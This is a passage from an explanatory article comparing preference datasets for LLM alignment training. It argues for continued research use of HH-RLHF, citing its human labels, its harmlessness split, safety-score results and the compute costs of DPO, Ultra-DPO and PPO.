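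Djuhera and colleagues used these scores to build UltraMix, a selection of 190,000 pairs from all five datasets. They first kept only pairs that had a well-written prompt and whose preferred response the reward model also scored higher. This version did worse than TuluDPO at coding and following instructions because the filter had removed too many useful examples. Adding back 20,000 pairs on mathematics, coding, information seeking and reasoning fixed this, and the final mix beat TuluDPO on all eight models.

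Djuhera and colleagues chose the five datasets because they appear often in research papers and on dataset hubs. HH-RLHF does too, but they left it out. The omission suggests that people who build training mixes no longer see it as a serious candidate, though people who compare losses still use it. It also means that the study cannot show how much worse HH-RLHF would do than the other five on models from 2025.

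### The case for keeping HH-RLHF

The best reason to keep using HH-RLHF is that people chose the preferred responses. Open human preference data are still scarce. According to the *RLHF Book*, as of 2026 nobody had released an open model together with all of its human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent human preference datasets released for models come from Nvidia's HelpSteer series. The book describes a contract of about $500,000 for new preference data as small, so most academic groups cannot easily collect their own.

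Studying how crowdworkers disagree, or how robust a loss is to their mistakes, requires human labels. GPT-4's scores would reveal little about either, because a language model makes different mistakes. HH-RLHF is also large enough to show how much human data a method needs. He et al. trained on 10%, 30%, 50% and 100% of it and found that Ultra-DPO trained on half the labels beat every rival method trained on all of them.

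Newer human data are not always better. When Ivison and colleagues trained a model on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. They suspect that the site's volunteers prefer more toxic replies. Training on HH-RLHF raised the score to 93.1, and no other dataset in the main comparison produced a higher one. HH-RLHF is also useful for research on harmlessness, which its harmless part covers and UltraFeedback's four aspects leave out.

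Using the same dataset also lets researchers compare a new method with several years of older work. The comparison is useful only if they retrain the older methods, which HH-RLHF makes practical. On four H100 GPUs, He and colleagues' DPO run with a 7-billion-parameter model took 18.7 GPU-hours, Ultra-DPO took 27.9 and PPO took 58.1, not counting SFT. The short dialogues help reduce the compute needed, since He and colleagues could limit the prompt and reply together to 512 tokens on HH-RLHF, compared with 2,048 on UltraFeedback.
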